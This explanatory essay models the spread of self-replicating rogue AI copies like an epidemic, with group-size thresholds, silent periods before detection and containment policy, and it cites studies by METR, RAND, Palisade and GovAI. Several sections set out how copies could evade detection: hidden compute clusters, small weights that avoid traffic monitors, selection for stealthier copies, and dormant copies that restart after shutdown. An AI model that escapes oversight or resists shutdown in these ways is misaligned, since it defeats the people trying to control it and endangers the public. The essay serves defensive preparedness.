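p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁₆) × (N/16)^(−β)

p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N systems succeeds, p₁₆ is the chance for a group of 16, and β measures how much systems gain from working together. In the example, p₁₆ is 10% and β is only 0.035, so doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%. Additions balance losses when the chance of success is 20%, so p(N) divided by 20% is the equivalent of R.

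| Systems working together | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Additions for each loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.0 |
| About 21,000 | 30% | 1.5 |

A group of 16 systems would dwindle, but a group of more than 463 would grow, even though the individual systems were equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A laboratory that tested only 16 systems would see them die out and could wrongly conclude that the model was safe in any number.

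Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast. They chose the values in the example to illustrate the effect, and OpenAI's published multi-agent results on hacking tasks stop at 16 agents. They also assume that defenders find the same fraction of systems however many there are. If a large group is easier to notice than a small one, the threshold would be higher or might not exist. They propose finding out by testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and repeating the tests for each new generation of models.

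If the effect is real, early detection helps more than the λ/δ calculation implies. Removing most of a cooperating group would also make the remaining members worse at spreading, and a group pushed below the threshold would tend to shrink even if detection did not improve further.

### Copies that become harder to find

The λ/δ calculation treats the silent period as fixed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on using public information to detect a loss of control over AI, predicts that early attempts to gain power will sometimes leave obvious traces, but that more capable agents may learn to leave fewer. Unlike presymptomatic people with COVID-19, who spread the virus without knowing it, an AI system might change its behaviour because someone is looking for it. The silent period measured in one outbreak would then underestimate the silent period in the next.

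Selection could have a similar effect even if no copy tried to hide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that are better at escaping detection would outcompete the others. Suppose there are 1,000 copies with an average silent period of four days, and one copy that averages 14 days and passes this trait to its offspring. At first the average copy makes 0.8 others, so the outbreak seems to be ending. After 60 days, there would be about 50 copies with the four-day period and, on average, about 2,200 with the 14-day period.

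This requires copies to differ in ways they pass on. Copies with identical weights can still differ in their instructions and saved notes. In Anthropic's experiments, notes left for later copies helped them do better at a setup task, so some useful differences can already build up across generations. The experiments did not test whether copies became harder to detect.

### Could authorities shut down a hidden population?

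In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered AI agents that could earn money and obtain their own computing power. It argued that shutting them down might be impractical once they had spread across many hidden clusters of computers. After speaking to specialists, METR concluded that agents good at staying anonymous could probably hide most of their clusters.

In terms of the λ/δ calculation, METR's concern is that the silent period of a well-hidden cluster could last for years. Detection would then be most useful before such clusters exist, while the first copies are still on monitored machines. Preparing a response after the agents had dispersed would be much less useful.

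A common reply is that a cluster of AI replicators becomes harder to hide as it grows, because buying more processors or doing more paid work leaves more for investigators to find. Governments could also restrict sales of the most powerful chips. These are good reasons to think authorities could keep a hidden population small, but weaker reasons to think they could eliminate it. Similarly, many governments held severe COVID-19 cases to a manageable number without ending transmission. A population of AI replicators that stays small might do little damage, or it might wait for hardware to become cheaper.

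Identity checks are another obstacle to growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) noted that models could not reliably pass the checks needed to rent cloud computing. Where such checks work, they lower λ, and cloud providers may notice failed attempts. The checks don't stop copies from taking over other people's machines, which is the route the Palisade and Toronto experiments tested.

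In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, several security experts argue that the danger is less immediate because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of the Palisade models had a weight file of about 119 gigabytes. Jeff Watkins, an AI officer at a consultancy, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

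If the experts are right, monitoring large transfers would keep the silent period short for companies at little extra cost. Jamieson O'Reilly's remark that even medium monitoring might spoil the laboratory results also supports this policy. The counterargument, from research on small models, is that a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer takes up far less space, and that a household with a smart oven has no security team. The experts' argument is strongest for large models on well-run networks, while METR's is about agents that have already moved beyond such networks. Both could be true, in which case the average silent period would depend mostly on the least monitored machines.

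Containment would also be difficult because no single organisation could order a shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that a company believes it has switched off but that still run elsewhere, with nobody overseeing them. Public health law in many countries lets officials isolate a patient with an infectious disease, but officials who found an AI replicator on thousands of private devices would first have to work out who was allowed to disconnect those devices.

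### Prepared responses

RAND, an American research institute, warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In the earlier example, a delay of a day and a half raised R from 0.8 to 1.1, so an organisation that starts discussing its thresholds after discovering a loss of control may already have lost its advantage.

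Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers agree on procedures for raising an alarm, practise them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also want governments to share information about where computing resources are. This would help detect self-copying AI early in data centres, but it would miss small models on household devices.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes that containment might involve cutting off what an AI system depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which stop a system automatically and are quick to reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. For an AI system that works against its overseers, he proposes increasingly severe measures, from closer monitoring and targeted isolation to shutting down networks and, as a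 last resort, power supplies.

The broadest of these measures resemble lockdowns, because they would affect machines that are not running a copy. If the silent period is 14 days and R is 2.8, general restrictions on networks would have to prevent about 64% of copying to bring R down to 1. If the silent period is four days, general restrictions would not be needed. Faster detection would also reduce the need to cut power, which could endanger people who depend on medical equipment.

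Even targeted isolation can include many uninfected contacts. During the SARS epidemic, only about 1% to 2% of the contacts that Hong Kong monitored fell ill. Disconnecting every machine that a discovered copy had reached might likewise cut off many clean ones. Owners would probably accept this more readily for a few hours than for several days, which is another reason to have a quick check ready in advance.

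GovAI's survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters deals with prevention, and it covers people who use AI to build destructive worms rather than AI systems that copy themselves. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round. They considered a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop, within three months, attacks powerful enough for a major worm. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

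The median respondent thought two policies would lower the risk compared with releasing a model's weights openly without safeguards. One was to keep the weights private and have the model refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give trusted defenders access four months before everyone else, so they could find and fix weaknesses first. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and others thought skilled attackers would get around the safeguards.

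GovAI collected these answers before AI models became much better at attacking software in 2026. The median expert expected the scenario's level of ability in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, dates that GovAI now considers conservative. The survey is useful here mainly as a reminder that defenders against AI replicators can lower λ as well as raise δ. If repairs to vulnerable machines halved the rate of copying in the earlier example, defenders would have ten days to find the average copy instead of five. A head start lets defenders slow copying without having to detect any copies, but it cannot protect devices whose makers no longer issue repairs.

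Ending the response too early could undo it. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system might leave dormant copies that restart once authorities relax containment, so he wants the threat removed before they do. Toronto's hospitals relaxed their SARS precautions too soon in 2003. Even waiting 20 days, as WHO required for SARS, might not be enough. If an AI replicator's silent period averages four days, a surviving copy has less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed for 20 days. If the average is 14 days, that chance rises to 24%, and defenders would have to wait about 64 days to reduce it to 1%. A dormant copy that uses almost no computing power and contacts no other machine may go unnoticed for much longer, so no waiting period based on active copies could rule it out.
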